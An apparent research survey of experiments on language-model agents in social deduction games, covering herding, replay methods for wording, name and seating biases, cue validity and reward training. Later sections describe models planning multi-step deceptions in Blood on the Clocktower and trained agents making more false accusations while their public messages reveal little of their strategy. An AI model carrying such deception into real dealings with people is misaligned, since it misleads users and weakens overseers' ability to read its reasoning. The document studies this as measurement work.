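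Differences in ability can also distort comparisons of persuasive and compliant models. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to score models on both tendencies, then had each model play 72 Werewolf games. The more persuasive models won 40% to 51% of their games, while the more compliant ones won 54% to 57% and identified roles more accurately. This suggests that forceful speakers don't always get their way. But the models came from different developers and generations, so the compliant ones may have won more because they reasoned better rather than because of their compliance.

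### Separating influence from shared evidence

Suppose Ada points out that Dan's two reports contradict each other, and four of the five other players then vote against him. Some of them would have done so anyway, because everyone heard both reports, so attributing all four votes to Ada's message would overstate her influence.

An analyst can run the same vote in many copies of the game, showing Ada's message in a randomly chosen half and leaving it out of the rest. If 80% of the votes go against Dan with the message and 70% without it, the message raised the share by 10 percentage points. The other 70 points come from shared evidence, earlier messages and the agents' existing habits. Comparing different games instead would mix the effect of Ada's message with the effect of whatever led her to send it.

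*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison outside games. Agents chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents made their choices independently. In 16 other groups of 720, agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and half of these groups saw the songs sorted by popularity. Because the songs were the same, any systematic difference between the independent agents and the groups could come only from the visible counts and, where it was used, the sorting.

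The counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. For every model, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among independent agents did. Models without a reasoning mode moved 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. GPT-5 was close to the level of people in an earlier music-download experiment, but the tasks differed too much for an exact comparison.

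In *Steering the Herd* (2025), by contrast, language-model agents needed a stronger public belief than ideal reasoners before they joined a cascade, because they overreacted to private clues that contradicted what they already believed. The results may differ because these agents had a private clue to weigh against the group's opinion, whereas the song agents had only a title when they made their first choice. A villager on the first day of Werewolf is often closer to the song agents' situation.

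Researchers can also test for influence by changing the rules of discussion, as Huang and Xiao did when they compared simultaneous statements with turn-taking. Mirakhor (2026) used staged discussion in a version of Among Us, where players first report what they saw, then make and answer accusations, and finally say how they will vote. In the original game, later speakers often copied earlier accusations, and Mirakhor attributes the resulting changes in votes to bandwagoning. A program that rejected poorly grounded messages cut copying from 24.9% to 8.4% of the innocent players' messages. Because each player's observations are recorded before the accusations begin, the analyst can also see who had independent evidence.

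These designs show whether other players changed an agent's mind, but an agent can be right to change its mind. Ada's message might alert Ben to a contradiction he had missed, in which case he has learned from her. To distinguish learning from herding, an analyst can vary what the accusers knew. In one version, three players accuse Dan at the same time, each citing something different that they saw. In the other, one player accuses Dan and two repeat the accusation. An agent that learns from others should become much more suspicious of Dan in the first version than in the second, while one that only counts accusers will react the same way to both.

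## Changing the wording and replaying the game

Cleo justified the vote by saying that Dan sounded certain. But Dan had also claimed to be the seer and accused a particular player, and Eva had just called Dan a liar without giving a reason. Any of these could have decided Cleo's vote. The log doesn't show which one did, because Dan's wording, the content of the claim and the situation in the game all occurred together.

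More logs would not solve the problem, because speakers fit their wording to the situation. In November 2026, Li and colleagues had a language model label the politeness of 1,429 statements from 30 ordinary Werewolf games. It labeled 88% of the statements blunt. The agents softened 18% of their recommendations but only 1% of their questions, so comparing blunt and polite statements would also mean comparing different kinds of statement. Village players softened 5% of their remarks to listeners they distrusted and 33% of those to listeners they trusted most, although the second figure comes from only 12 remarks. If politeness and trust went together in a log, the trust might therefore have come before the politeness.

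### Restarting from a saved point

An experimenter can use counterfactual replay to separate the effect of the wording from everything else. The program saves the game just before Dan's reply, including the roles and everything each player has seen. It restarts from that point with a reworded reply and lets the other players respond. Their votes can differ from the original ones only because of the new wording or random variation in the agents' answers.

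A replay control measures the random variation by restarting the game from the same point with Dan's original reply. Suppose Cleo again votes against Eva in 80 of 100 such reruns, and in 74 of 100 reruns with the new wording. Without the control, an analyst would attribute all 26 changed votes to the new wording, although about 20 would have changed anyway. The remaining difference of six is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

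### Storing content apart from wording

The new wording must keep the old meaning. This is easier to ensure when an agent chooses a structured move before putting it into words, as in the games of Li and colleagues. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this move a predicate in *LURK Werewolf* and store it separately, so the program can later reword the sentence without changing its content.

When Zou and colleagues let agents read sentences instead of bare predicates, 52.6% of later decisions changed. Whether the sentences were formal or casual made no reliable difference. Some of those decisions would have changed in a plain rerun, so the 52.6% doesn't measure the effect of style. In later experiments by Li and colleagues, which used a different model, agents changed 30% of their trust ratings when the experimenters had changed nothing.

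Li and colleagues used the same framework with seven agents running on DeepSeek Flash. Their first experiment varied linguistic range, the variety of vocabulary and sentence structure that a speaker uses. A rewriter produced a plainer version of each statement, a richer version, and a neutral paraphrase that changed the words but kept the original linguistic range. The other players saw only the final sentence.

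In one message, player 7 urges the sheriff, player 2, to have player 1 executed, arguing that player 1 had only suppressed the seer's information and turned attention to player 4. In the plainer version, player 1 tried to "shut down the Seer's info" and "push the blame" onto player 4, where the richer version has "stifle" and "divert suspicion".

Each rewrite had to pass two checks before it entered the game. A set of rules compared its player numbers, roles, actions and expressions of doubt with those in the original. A second model, GPT Luna 5.6, then checked that the rewrite kept every reason and, if the rules had flagged a missing action or role, that it recommended the same action. If a rewrite failed, the rewriter tried once more. If that attempt also failed, the players received the original sentence, which happened for about 1% of the statements in the first experiment.

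The checks were good but not perfect. The richer version of player 7's message passed, although it begins by telling player 2 "as Sheriff, I'd direct" the execution toward player 1. A listener could think player 7 is claiming to be the sheriff.

People could tell the versions apart. In a pilot study, two researchers read 62 pairs of passages without knowing which version was which, and both gave the expected answer for 82% of the pairs. They were right about every pair that included a richer passage. They disagreed only on the subtler contrasts, between plainer and neutral passages or between neutral and original ones.

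### The results of 4,335 replays

The researchers played 30 games and saved each one at the start of every day. They then replayed each day with one player's statements rewritten, taking each living player in turn, which gave 289 combinations of player and day. For each combination, they ran the control twice and each of the three versions once, making 1,445 replays. A second experiment, on politeness, added 2,890 replays. Every replay covered a single day, from the discussion through the vote and the night to the next trust ratings.

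To reduce noise, all replays of a combination shared the same stored answers up to the chosen player's first statement. Even so, 14.2% of the other players' votes in the control differed from the original game. DeepSeek Flash can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. In the politeness experiment, 16.0% of votes changed in the control.

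The table shows how much more often decisions changed with rewritten statements, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Votes | Night targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer minus control | +2.1 (−0.7 to 4.8) | +1.7 (−1.0 to 4.4) |
| Neutral minus control | −2.1 (−4.5 to 0.2) | −1.0 (−3.6 to 1.7) |
| Richer minus control | +1.8 (−0.8 to 4.6) | +2.5 (0.2 to 5.2) |
| Plainer minus neutral | +4.2 (1.3 to 7.3) | +2.7 (−0.4 to 6.0) |
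| Richer minus neutral | +3.9 (1.2 to 6.5) | +3.4 (0.6 to 6.6) |

The plainer and the richer wording each changed about 4 percentage points more of the votes than the neutral paraphrase did. About half of this difference arises because the neutral paraphrase changed fewer votes than the control, which replayed the game with the original words. This part is probably chance, because it's hard to see why a paraphrase would keep votes closer to the original game than the original words do. The comparison with the control suggests an effect of about 2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

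Li and colleagues suggest that agents may react to a change in style rather than to a particular level of language. In the pilot, the richer versions changed 46% of the words and the plainer ones 25%, yet their effects on votes were almost the same, which suggests that the amount of rewriting alone does not explain the pattern.

Rewriting hardly changed how much players trusted each other. Players rated each other's reliability from 1 to 10, and in the control these ratings differed from those in the original game by 0.62 points on average. Rewriting changed this average difference by at most 0.01 points, and the intervals for the change stay within 0.03 of zero.

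That measure ignores direction, so it could miss a small loss of trust. Suppose 30% of ratings move by two points on a rerun, half up and half down. If a speaker's plain language changed the split to 12% up and 18% down, the average size of the changes would still be 0.6 points, but the average rating would drop by 0.12 points. A second measure, the average rating that village players give the speaker, would detect this drop. It was only 0.01 points lower with plainer wording than with the neutral paraphrase (interval −0.05 to 0.03). The agents therefore did not trust a speaker noticeably less for using plainer language.

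### Thirty games and fifteen tests

The 1,445 replays all start from the same 30 games, so they are not independent observations. Li and colleagues therefore averaged the differences within each game and treated the game as the unit of analysis. They computed their intervals by resampling whole games, as Huang and Xiao did.

The researchers calculated p-values with a sign-flip test. Suppose plainer wording changed votes more often than the neutral paraphrase in five games, by 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3 percentage points, and less often in a sixth, by 2 points. The average difference is +4 points. If the wording had no effect, each game's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Six games give 64 possible combinations of signs. Only four produce an average at least 4 points from zero: the observed one, the one with all six positive, and these two with every sign reversed. The p-value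 is therefore 4/64, or about 0.06. Thirty games give more than a billion combinations, so the researchers drew 5,000 at random.

Their table of results contains 15 tests, from five comparisons on three measures. If none of the effects existed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 54% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 15, the second smallest by 14, and so on, then raising any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match.

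| Comparison | p-value | Multiplied by | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer minus neutral, votes | 0.009 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Plainer minus neutral, votes | 0.020 | 14 | 0.28 |
| Richer minus neutral, night targets | 0.030 | 13 | 0.39 |

None of the corrected p-values is below 0.05. Together, the three small p-values are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all three comparisons use the same neutral replays. If votes and night targets happened to change less often than usual in those replays, all three differences would be overestimated.

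An effect of several points would still fit the intervals, so wording may affect votes despite the correction. A new experiment with a single comparison chosen in advance would need no correction. Judging from the width of the published intervals, that experiment would need roughly 100 games for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. Li and colleagues spent about $35 in model fees on the first experiment, so the larger one might cost around $120.

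### Politeness and the limits of the rewrites

The politeness experiment compared blunt statements with friendly ones. In one example, the friendly version adds "let's stick together on this one" to a call for the sheriff's execution. Depending on the setting, speakers were blunt to everyone, friendly to everyone, friendly only to players they trusted, or friendly only to players they distrusted. None of these settings had a clear effect on votes, and no effect on night targets remained significant after correction for 12 tests. Village players trusted speakers who were friendly to everyone 0.08 points less, but this analysis was exploratory and uncorrected.

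Two researchers judged whether the politeness rewriter had preserved the meaning of 52 statements. One answered yes for 46 and the other for 37, and Cohen's kappa between them was only 0.14. Kappa exaggerates their disagreement because both said yes most of the time, and they agreed on 37 of the 52. Most of the statements they flagged were indirect hints, a style that Li and colleagues dropped from the replays. In the two styles that remained, both researchers accepted 7 of 10 blunt rewrites and 11 of 13 friendly ones.

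The experiment found no clear effect, so the main risk from changes in meaning is that the lost content canceled out an effect of politeness. Such changes would be a more serious problem if the experiment had found a large effect, because they could explain it. When speakers were blunt to everyone, the experiment also used the original text in place of 11% of the rewrites, which would make any effect of bluntness look smaller.

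The first experiment covers only a modest range of language. Qwen3.5-27B, which rewrote the passages for the pilot, also rated 18 of the plainer ones on the European scale for language learners. It placed 11 in the advanced band, 7 in the intermediate band and none in the beginner band. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how agents treat a player with a weak command of English. The human raters also rated only passages from the pilot, not the DeepSeek rewrites that the players read.

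The replays last one day, so they can't show whether a manner of speaking builds or erodes trust over a whole game. In replays of the second day or later, the other players had already read the speaker's earlier statements in the original style, so they may have reacted to the sudden change rather than to the new style itself. All the evidence comes from one model in one seven-player version of Werewolf.

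The most important restriction is that the rewriter had to keep each speaker exactly as certain as before. Li and colleagues left out deferential politeness for this reason, because it works mainly by hedging. The experiments therefore do not test whether agents follow confident speakers, as Cleo followed Dan. A replay could make Dan hesitant, but saying that Eva may be a werewolf is a different claim from saying that Eva is one. An honest speaker's certainty is also evidence, so some change in the votes would be reasonable.

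Watanabe and Kano (2025), in *Influence of Utterance Impressions on Decision-Making in LLM-to-LLM Discussions*, tried to steer votes in a Werewolf contest with negative remarks about a player. Their results suggest that direct calls to vote against that player, and the number of agents making them, may affect votes more than hints of unease.

### Replacing a whole statement in MafiaScope

Karpov and colleagues replayed games from the moment of a vote. In MafiaScope, the voter's statement contains both its reasons and its vote. For each of 11 saved decisions, the program generated 500 alternative statements and chose 19 that differed as much as possible in target and wording. It then switched off the private probes and played the game to the end once with each of the 19 and once with the original statement.

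| How the researchers chose the decisions | Decisions | Continuations | Village wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote against an innocent player, with a mafia member correctly named in the voter's report | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Vote against an innocent player, with no mafia member correctly named | 5 | 100 | 6 |
| At random | 3 | 60 | 17 |

The mafia won all 11 continuations with the original statement, while the village won 26 of the 209, or 12%, with a replacement. This is weak evidence that better statements could have saved the village, because if the village won 12% of continuations whatever the voter said, it would still lose all 11 of the original ones about a quarter of the time.

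The same problem affects individual decisions. At one vote by a player named Dana, three of the 20 versions of the statement led to a village win and the original did not. Each version ran only once, so an analyst can't tell whether those three statements were better or the wins were due to chance. An experimenter would need about 120 continuations of each statement to distinguish one that wins 15% of the time from one that wins 30%.

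More continuations would not show whether the words or the vote caused a difference in outcomes, because a replacement can change both. A vote against a different player changes the count directly, even if nobody reads the reasons. Karpov and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for repeated controls. An experimenter could separate the two causes by combining two wordings with two targets and running all four versions many times. The difference in outcomes between wordings with the same target would measure the effect of the words.

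A test by Cui and colleagues has a similar weakness. They had models write villager and werewolf speeches for the same situations. The werewolf speeches contained more words expressing certainty, but both the role and the instruction differed, so either could explain the result.

### Swapping names and genders

When the program deals roles at random, a player's name should carry no information about its role, so names are a convenient surface cue to test. The experimenter can swap two names throughout the history without rewriting any arguments.

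*The artificial wolves of Millers Hollow* (Dana, Feuillade–Montixi and Tavernier, 2023) reports an early sign of name bias in GPT-3.5 agents. In 50 games with two werewolves and three villagers, the agents voted too often against Benjamin and too rarely against Sophia, relative to how often each was a werewolf. The names may not have influenced the voters directly, because a GPT-4 moderator chose who spoke next and might have given Benjamin and Sophia different chances to speak.

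In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) measured name bias in 14,000 games with ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and the older Mistral 7B. In their four-player Mini-Mafia, the mafia player kills a random villager, and the detective always learns who the mafia player is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The program assigned the roles at random. Players named Bob won 56.0% of their games and players named Diana 53.8%. This difference of 2.2 percentage points is about three times its standard error, but it is the largest of the six pairwise differences among the four names, so it probably overstates the bias somewhat.

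Random assignment shows that the name caused the difference, but not how. Each agent's own prompt also contained its name, so agents called Bob may have spoken more persuasively instead of receiving more trust for the same words. A replay could distinguish these explanations by keeping every message the same and changing the names only in the voter's copy of the history.

Replaying a game with the names swapped could also help explain a single vote. In one of Costa and Vicente's games, Diana correctly announced that Bob was the mafia player, but Alice, played by Claude Sonnet 4, voted against Diana. They offer this as an example of name bias. However, Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 50.6% of the time as a villager, so it would often have made this mistake whatever the names. If Alice made the mistake less often over many reruns with Bob's and Diana's names swapped, name bias would be a better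 explanation.

In *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared decisions from the same point in a game, using agents that ran on GLM-3, now an old model. In 96 seven-player Werewolf games, they gave or withheld a player's gender, or reversed the genders of all the other players. In another 70 games, they used names such as Scott and Judith instead. More than half of the votes changed when they added names. When they reversed the other players' genders, villagers kept the same target only about 44% of the time.

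Zhang and colleagues interpret these changes as discrimination, but they report no reruns with the prompt unchanged. If GLM-3 changed half of its votes when rerun with the same prompt, most of the apparent bias would disappear. The trust ratings show that counting changes without this control can be misleading. After the genders were reversed, agents gave everyone the same ratings as before in only about 12% of cases. But in the control replays of Li and colleagues, each rating had a 30% chance of changing. At that rate, if the changes were independent, an agent would repeat all six of its ratings about 12% of the time (0.7⁶).

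The direction of the choices is better evidence, since random variation should not favor one gender. Werewolves attacked women more often than men, and guards protected men more often. Some agents mentioned gender in their reasoning, including a guard that chose to protect the only other male player. A control that replaced Scott with Keith would help show whether gender or any change of name affects the votes.

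### Seats, speaking order and lists of players

A player's seat often determines when it speaks. In Mini-Mafia, where the speaking order was random, mafia players won 41.5% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 35.4% overall. For detectives, the figures were 71.7% and 64.6%, while villagers gained nothing. These differences understate the advantage because the overall rates include games in which the player spoke last. If each survivor spoke last in a third of the games, speaking last rather than earlier raised the win rate by about 9 percentage points for the mafia player and 11 for the detective.

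Speaking last may help because the last speaker can answer every accusation and nobody can reply, even if voters have no bias toward the most recent message. An experimenter could test for that bias by replaying only the vote with the same messages in a different order, as long as no message comes before one it answers. The value of a late turn also depends on the game. In Fu's games, speaking in the middle or late slightly hurt the impostor.

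The prompt for a vote usually lists the possible targets, and an agent may favor a particular position on that list. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) describes a test for this bias in other games with hidden information. The test reverses the order of the options and compares the agents' choices with those in the usual order, using repeated runs in the usual order as the control. An agent that always took the first option would score 1 for change, and one that chose by content would score 0. In the three main results, the language models' scores were 73% to 81% of the way from 1 to 0.

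Reversing the list can't distinguish a preference for the first place from a preference for a particular label. Sobotka and colleagues separated the two in simple strategic games by changing the labels as well as the order. The models they tested favored the option labeled A even when it came second. If Werewolf agents vote too often against player 1, an experimenter could move player 1 to the end of the list and then, in a second set of replays, give that player a different number.

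## When a cue and the correct inference disagree

An agent that reacts to a player's silence, hesitation or role announcement may be voting sensibly, because these cues, unlike the player's name, can reveal something about the player's role.

Cue validity is how well a cue predicts a player's true role in a given set of games. It depends on how the players behave, so it can change when their behavior changes. Suppose that in two sets of games, a villager in Ben's position faces five other players, two of whom are werewolves. In set A, werewolves keep quiet to avoid mistakes. In set B, they have noticed that quiet players attract votes, so they talk more than the villagers.

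| | Werewolves who are quiet | Village players who are quiet | Chance that a quiet player is a werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Set B | 20% | 40% | 25% |

Among the five other players in set A, there are on average 1.2 quiet werewolves (2 × 0.6) and 0.9 quiet village players (3 × 0.3), so 57% of the quiet players are werewolves (1.2/2.1). In set B the averages are 0.4 and 1.2, which gives 25%. A random vote would hit a werewolf 40% of the time. Ben's rule of voting against quiet players therefore does better than random voting in set A and worse in set B.

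An analyst can test an agent by moving it from set A to set B and counting its votes against quiet players. About 42% of the other players are quiet in set A and 32% in set B, so an agent that ignored silence would vote against quiet players at roughly those rates. An agent that votes against them 80% of the time in both sets has a fixed habit, while one whose rate falls from 80% in set A to 10% in set B has adjusted to the change.

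The test is fair only if the agent can find out that the cue's meaning has changed. It might see the revealed roles from earlier games, or read a rule that changes what some players want. An agent can learn from past results that quiet players tend to be innocent without learning why. A new rule is a harder test, because the agent has to work out what the cue will mean before seeing any results.

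### When citizens stopped announcing their role

In Huang and Xiao's experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, claiming to be a citizen lost nearly all its validity as a cue within a few games. In the first game of each of 23 series with simultaneous statements, before the agents had strategy notes from earlier games, 91% of citizens and 30% of mafia members said on the first day that they were citizens.

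At those rates, a game with 13 citizens and 3 mafia members has an average of 1.2 citizens and 2.1 mafia members who make no announcement. A player who makes no announcement is therefore a mafia member 64% of the time, compared with 19% for a random player. The groups eliminated a mafia member on the first day in 13 of the 23 games, while random votes would have done so in about four. The researchers estimate that the missing announcement explains about 40% of the difference in how the groups treated mafia members and citizens, so voters also used other cues.

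Citizens' announcement rate fell to 21% by the second and third games and settled at 13%, while the mafia's fell to 0.6% or less. A player who made no announcement was now a mafia member about 21% of the time, hardly more often than a random player. First-day accuracy fell from 3.0 times chance to 1.7 and then 1.2.

This fall does not show that the voters reasoned worse, because even a voter who made perfect use of announcements could now have beaten chance by only about 12% on that cue. For the same reason, the hit rate can't show whether agents stopped suspecting players who made no announcement. A better measure would be how often voters spare players who announce, since mafia members made only 4 of 935 late announcements. Across all the games with simultaneous statements, groups eliminated the few announcing mafia members at 1.79 times the expected rate (interval 1.01 to 2.68). Announcing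 therefore seems to have given them little protection, although players already under suspicion may have been more likely to announce.

The researchers used text extractors to find the announcements. In a blind check by hand, all 50 detected claims were correct, so precision was high. Low recall would be a bigger problem for this finding, because citizens who began to announce in new words would seem to have stopped announcing. But the matching fall in vote accuracy makes this unlikely to explain most of the change.

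Huang and Xiao then tested whether the notes were responsible. They took six sets of notes, each from a group that had played 60 games, and gave each set to agents playing the same 40 new deals. With blank notes, 95% of citizens announced their role. Across the six sets, the share ranged from 2% to 24%.

It is less clear whether the agents had understood the cue. They had a reason to stop announcing, since the mafia killed citizens who announced 1.37 times as often as expected. But in the second games, citizens whose notes did not mention announcements announced only 18.8% of the time. Citizens also announced less when given notes from groups that had always played in silence. The researchers can't rule out that having any notes in the prompt disrupts the original habit of announcing.

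The same cue had failed even in the first games when players spoke in turn, because mafia members could copy it. Only 2% of them claimed to be citizens when nobody before them had done so, but 39% did after hearing three such claims. Groups eliminated a mafia member on the first day in 1 of 23 games, and in 4 of 40 further games with blank notes. Those 5 eliminations in 63 games are less than half of the roughly 12 expected from random voting. When players made their statements simultaneously, the same model with the same untrained habits had eliminated mafia members on the first day at three times the chance rate.

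### A player who wants to look guilty

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) changes the meaning of suspicious behavior by including a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote the Jester out. When that happens, the villagers and the werewolves both lose immediately. The ten players are the Jester, two werewolves, a doctor and six villagers, and there is no seer.

Suspicious behavior is a poor reason to vote against a player unless the voter can tell a careless werewolf from a Jester. After every statement, the other players scored how suspicious it seemed, from 0 to 1. Jesters and werewolves both averaged about 0.65 to 0.81, while villagers and doctors averaged 0.22 to 0.51. In 60 games with three models from 2024 and 2025, the Jester won 33, the villagers 22 and the werewolves 5.

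According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4.1 werewolves vote the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games. Those percentages are actually the share of games in which at least one werewolf voted for the Jester, which was 7 of 10 in one condition and 6 of 10 in another, where the Jester's prompt included lessons from earlier games. The group did eliminate the Jester on the first day in all 13 of those games, but elimination took at least five votes, so the two werewolves could not have done it alone. In the other seven games the Jester never spoke, so the GPT-4.1 players voted out every Jester who did speak.

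The same player was the Jester in every game of a condition, so that player's name could have influenced the votes. Mittal checked this by shuffling the roles in further GPT-4.1 games. In 93% of the 30 shuffled games with lessons, at least one werewolf voted for the Jester on the first day, which rules out the name as the main cause. DeepSeek-V3.1's werewolves made this vote in 2 or 3 of 10 games, and Llama 3.3 70B's in 3 to 5, depending on the condition and the ballot.

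When an ordinary villager replaced the Jester, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games. With the Jester and shuffled roles, they won 35% (another table gives 28% for the same condition). Mittal interprets the gap as a failure to reason about the Jester's aims, but part of it comes from the harder rules. If the villagers could always narrow the suspects to the Jester and the two werewolves but could not tell them apart, voting among the three at random would remove both werewolves before the Jester in 2/3 × 1/2, or one third, of games, ignoring night kills. Villagers who understand the problem but lack the evidence to solve it could therefore also win about 35% of games.

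The first-day votes are harder to excuse. GPT-4.1's groups removed the Jester first in all 13 games in which the Jester spoke, while a random choice among three suspects would do so only a third of the time. A voter who considered that a Jester tries to stand out and a werewolf tries not to would have some reason to spare the most conspicuous suspect.

A werewolf's vote for the Jester is even more revealing, because the werewolf knows who its partner is. Suppose nine players are alive and someone other than the partner looks very suspicious to the werewolf. If 80% of Jesters but only 10% of village players look that suspicious, the suspect is the Jester with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 6 × 0.1), or 57%, so voting for that player risks losing the game immediately.

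Something other than reliance on the cue may explain the werewolf's vote. The werewolves' prompt included a warning not to vote for someone acting "too suspicious", but also an instruction to imitate a genuine villager and blend in. A werewolf who expects the vote to fail may join it to look like a villager, and one who expects it to pass may think its own vote makes no difference. The werewolf may also have mistaken the Jester for a clumsy villager, whose elimination would help the werewolves.

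To test whether players could have recognized the Jester, Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read finished transcripts and name each player's role. It labeled the Jester correctly 25.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing randomly among four roles. Mittal concludes that the transcripts contain no signal separating Jesters from werewolves, but one model's failure to find a signal doesn't establish that none exists. Whether one exists also matters little for the werewolves, who only have to tell the Jester from the village players, and the Jester's suspicion scores were far from theirs.

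Just before the vote, the experimenter could privately ask a werewolf how likely its target is to be the Jester. If it answers 60% and still votes against that player, it has recognized the danger and acted against its own interest. To test the villagers, the experimenter could show them the same transcript with and without the Jester rule in the prompt. A villager that reasons about players' aims should become less willing to vote for the most suspicious player when the rule is included, while one that reacts only to suspicious behavior will vote the same way.

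The Jesters' notes give some evidence that they reason about what others will infer. One of DeepSeek-V3.1's lessons was to appear wolf-like without appearing to be on the villagers' side. Mittal used regular expressions to sort 141 such lessons by depth, and put 15.4% of DeepSeek's in the deepest category, compared with 4.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. Two language-model judges ranked the three models in the same order. But their labels for individual lessons agreed with those from the regular expressions no better than chance (kappas of −0.005 and −0.054), so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single label.

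### Fabricated evidence in Blood on the Clocktower

Stronger players can fake more than how they speak. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf in which nearly every player has a special power. An evil team led by a Demon plays against a larger good team, which wins by executing the Demon. One model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team.

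In one game, GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. The Baron, an evil teammate whose power had already taken effect, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did so, and the good team executed the Baron. A good player with the power to learn an executed player's role then confirmed the accusation. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table, and evil won.

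The good players had reasoned from a true and relevant fact but misjudged how much weight to give it. Suppose a villager thinks the supposed Investigator is equally likely to be honest or lying, and a real Investigator's accusation leads to an evil player half the time. If liars accuse their own teammates 5% of the time, a confirmed accusation raises the probability of honesty to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If liars do so 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 56%. A confirmed accusation is therefore also a cue, whose validity depends on how often evil players accuse their teammates.

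In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against the older Opus 4.6. The good team had correctly identified the Demon. One evil player could become the new Demon if the old one died, so she joined the call to execute it. She added that if the game continued afterwards, this would show that a player claiming to be the Saint had lied, and the village should execute that player next. The claim was true, and the good team loses if the Saint is executed. The Saint agreed to the plan because they were sure that the Demon's execution would end the game.

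The evil player had arranged for the village to make a true observation, that the game continued, and had given them a false explanation for it in advance. A voter could resist that explanation only by asking what else might keep the game going after the Demon's death. An analyst who scored the good team's justifications by whether they cited evidence would rate them highly in both games.

Patel estimates that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is about 430 Elo points above Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of games between them. The rating combines skill at deceiving with skill at detecting deception. The two games show how well newer models can plan a deception. An analyst could measure detection by scoring the good team's beliefs before and after each fabricated clue, and by checking whether players who had already seen an evil team sacrifice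 a member gave less weight to the next confirmed accusation.

### What training on wins teaches

Researchers can also train a model on the games. If winning requires working out who is lying, a model that learns to win might also learn to do that. Two studies from late 2026 came to different conclusions about whether a reward for winning is enough to teach this skill.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October) used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When the only reward was for winning, the results were erratic. In Werewolf, the win rate peaked at about 0.88 during training and ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. The researchers conclude that a win or loss is too sparse and noisy a signal, because it depends on many statements and on what the other players do.

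They got steadier gains by rewarding correct answers about hidden roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at naming each player's side in Avalon rose from 0.55 to 0.78. Part of that gain may be small in substance, since answering "good" for everyone would score 0.60 in a standard five-player game and 0.67 with six players. Three other models finished between 0.69 and 0.71, hardly above that fixed answer. (The Avalon curve for a fifth model, DeepSeek-7B, is a placeholder.)

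The Werewolf results are better evidence of inference because they show how beliefs changed during the game. The score is F1 for naming the werewolves from the position of a villager played by Qwen2.5-7B.

| After discussion on | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

At the start of training, the model did worse as evidence accumulated. By the end, it did much better on later days than on earlier ones, as a player who used the evidence would. Some of this improvement may come simply from ruling out dead players. The model may also have learned the verbal habits of the players in its training games, which would be valid cues in those games but perhaps not in others. Testing it on games between unfamiliar models would show how much of the gain depends on these habits.

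Training can also make an agent's text less informative. In Avalon, the Assassin can win at the end by naming Merlin, and this was the one role that clearly improved when winning was the only reward. Its messages became shorter as it won more. It often agreed briefly during the missions and saved its effort for the final guess, so an analyst would have seen little sign of progress in its public reasoning.

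He and colleagues (November) had more success with a reward for winning. After the imitation stage, they compared eight plays of every deal so that the reward reflected the model's choices more than luck. Qwen3-4B's win rate against Gemma3-27B rose from 33% to 81% in the three games it trained on. The trained model's votes became far more accurate, but much of its speech turned into calls for votes and copies of earlier speeches.

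In one of their Werewolf games, the seer reported that Donald was innocent, then called it suspicious that Kathleen and Laura were pushing for a vote against Shirley. The other three villagers copied the accusation almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four voted against Kathleen, who was a werewolf. The seer's night check had cleared Donald but had not exposed Kathleen, so the accusation they copied was not based on certain knowledge.

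Such copying may work as a convention. If every villager repeats the seer's speech and the werewolves don't know to do so, the repetition reveals who is on the village's side, much as early announcements did in the games of Huang and Xiao. Training also led the larger Qwen3-32B, when playing a villager, to announce its role in 53% of first-day speeches, up from 18%. In Huang and Xiao's games, by contrast, citizens gave up announcements. The difference may be because He and colleagues trained against an opponent that never changed, so its werewolves could not learn to imitate the villagers.

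A test against Qwen3.8-27B, which Qwen3-4B had not faced in training, partly addresses this concern. On the side that has to find the hidden players, Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 41% after imitation to 57% after reward training. This gain was about the same as against Gemma, so the model had not merely learned Gemma's habits. But copies of the trained model filled the whole team in both tests, so a private convention among them would still have worked against the new opponent.

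For hidden players, the gain did depend on the opponent. The win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma and stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. After reward training, hidden players accused people they knew to be innocent in 34% of speeches, up from 22% after imitation, and stated known falsehoods in 8%, down from 13%. An accusation is harder to refute from the record than a false statement of fact, so a voter who only looks for contradictions will catch fewer of these players.

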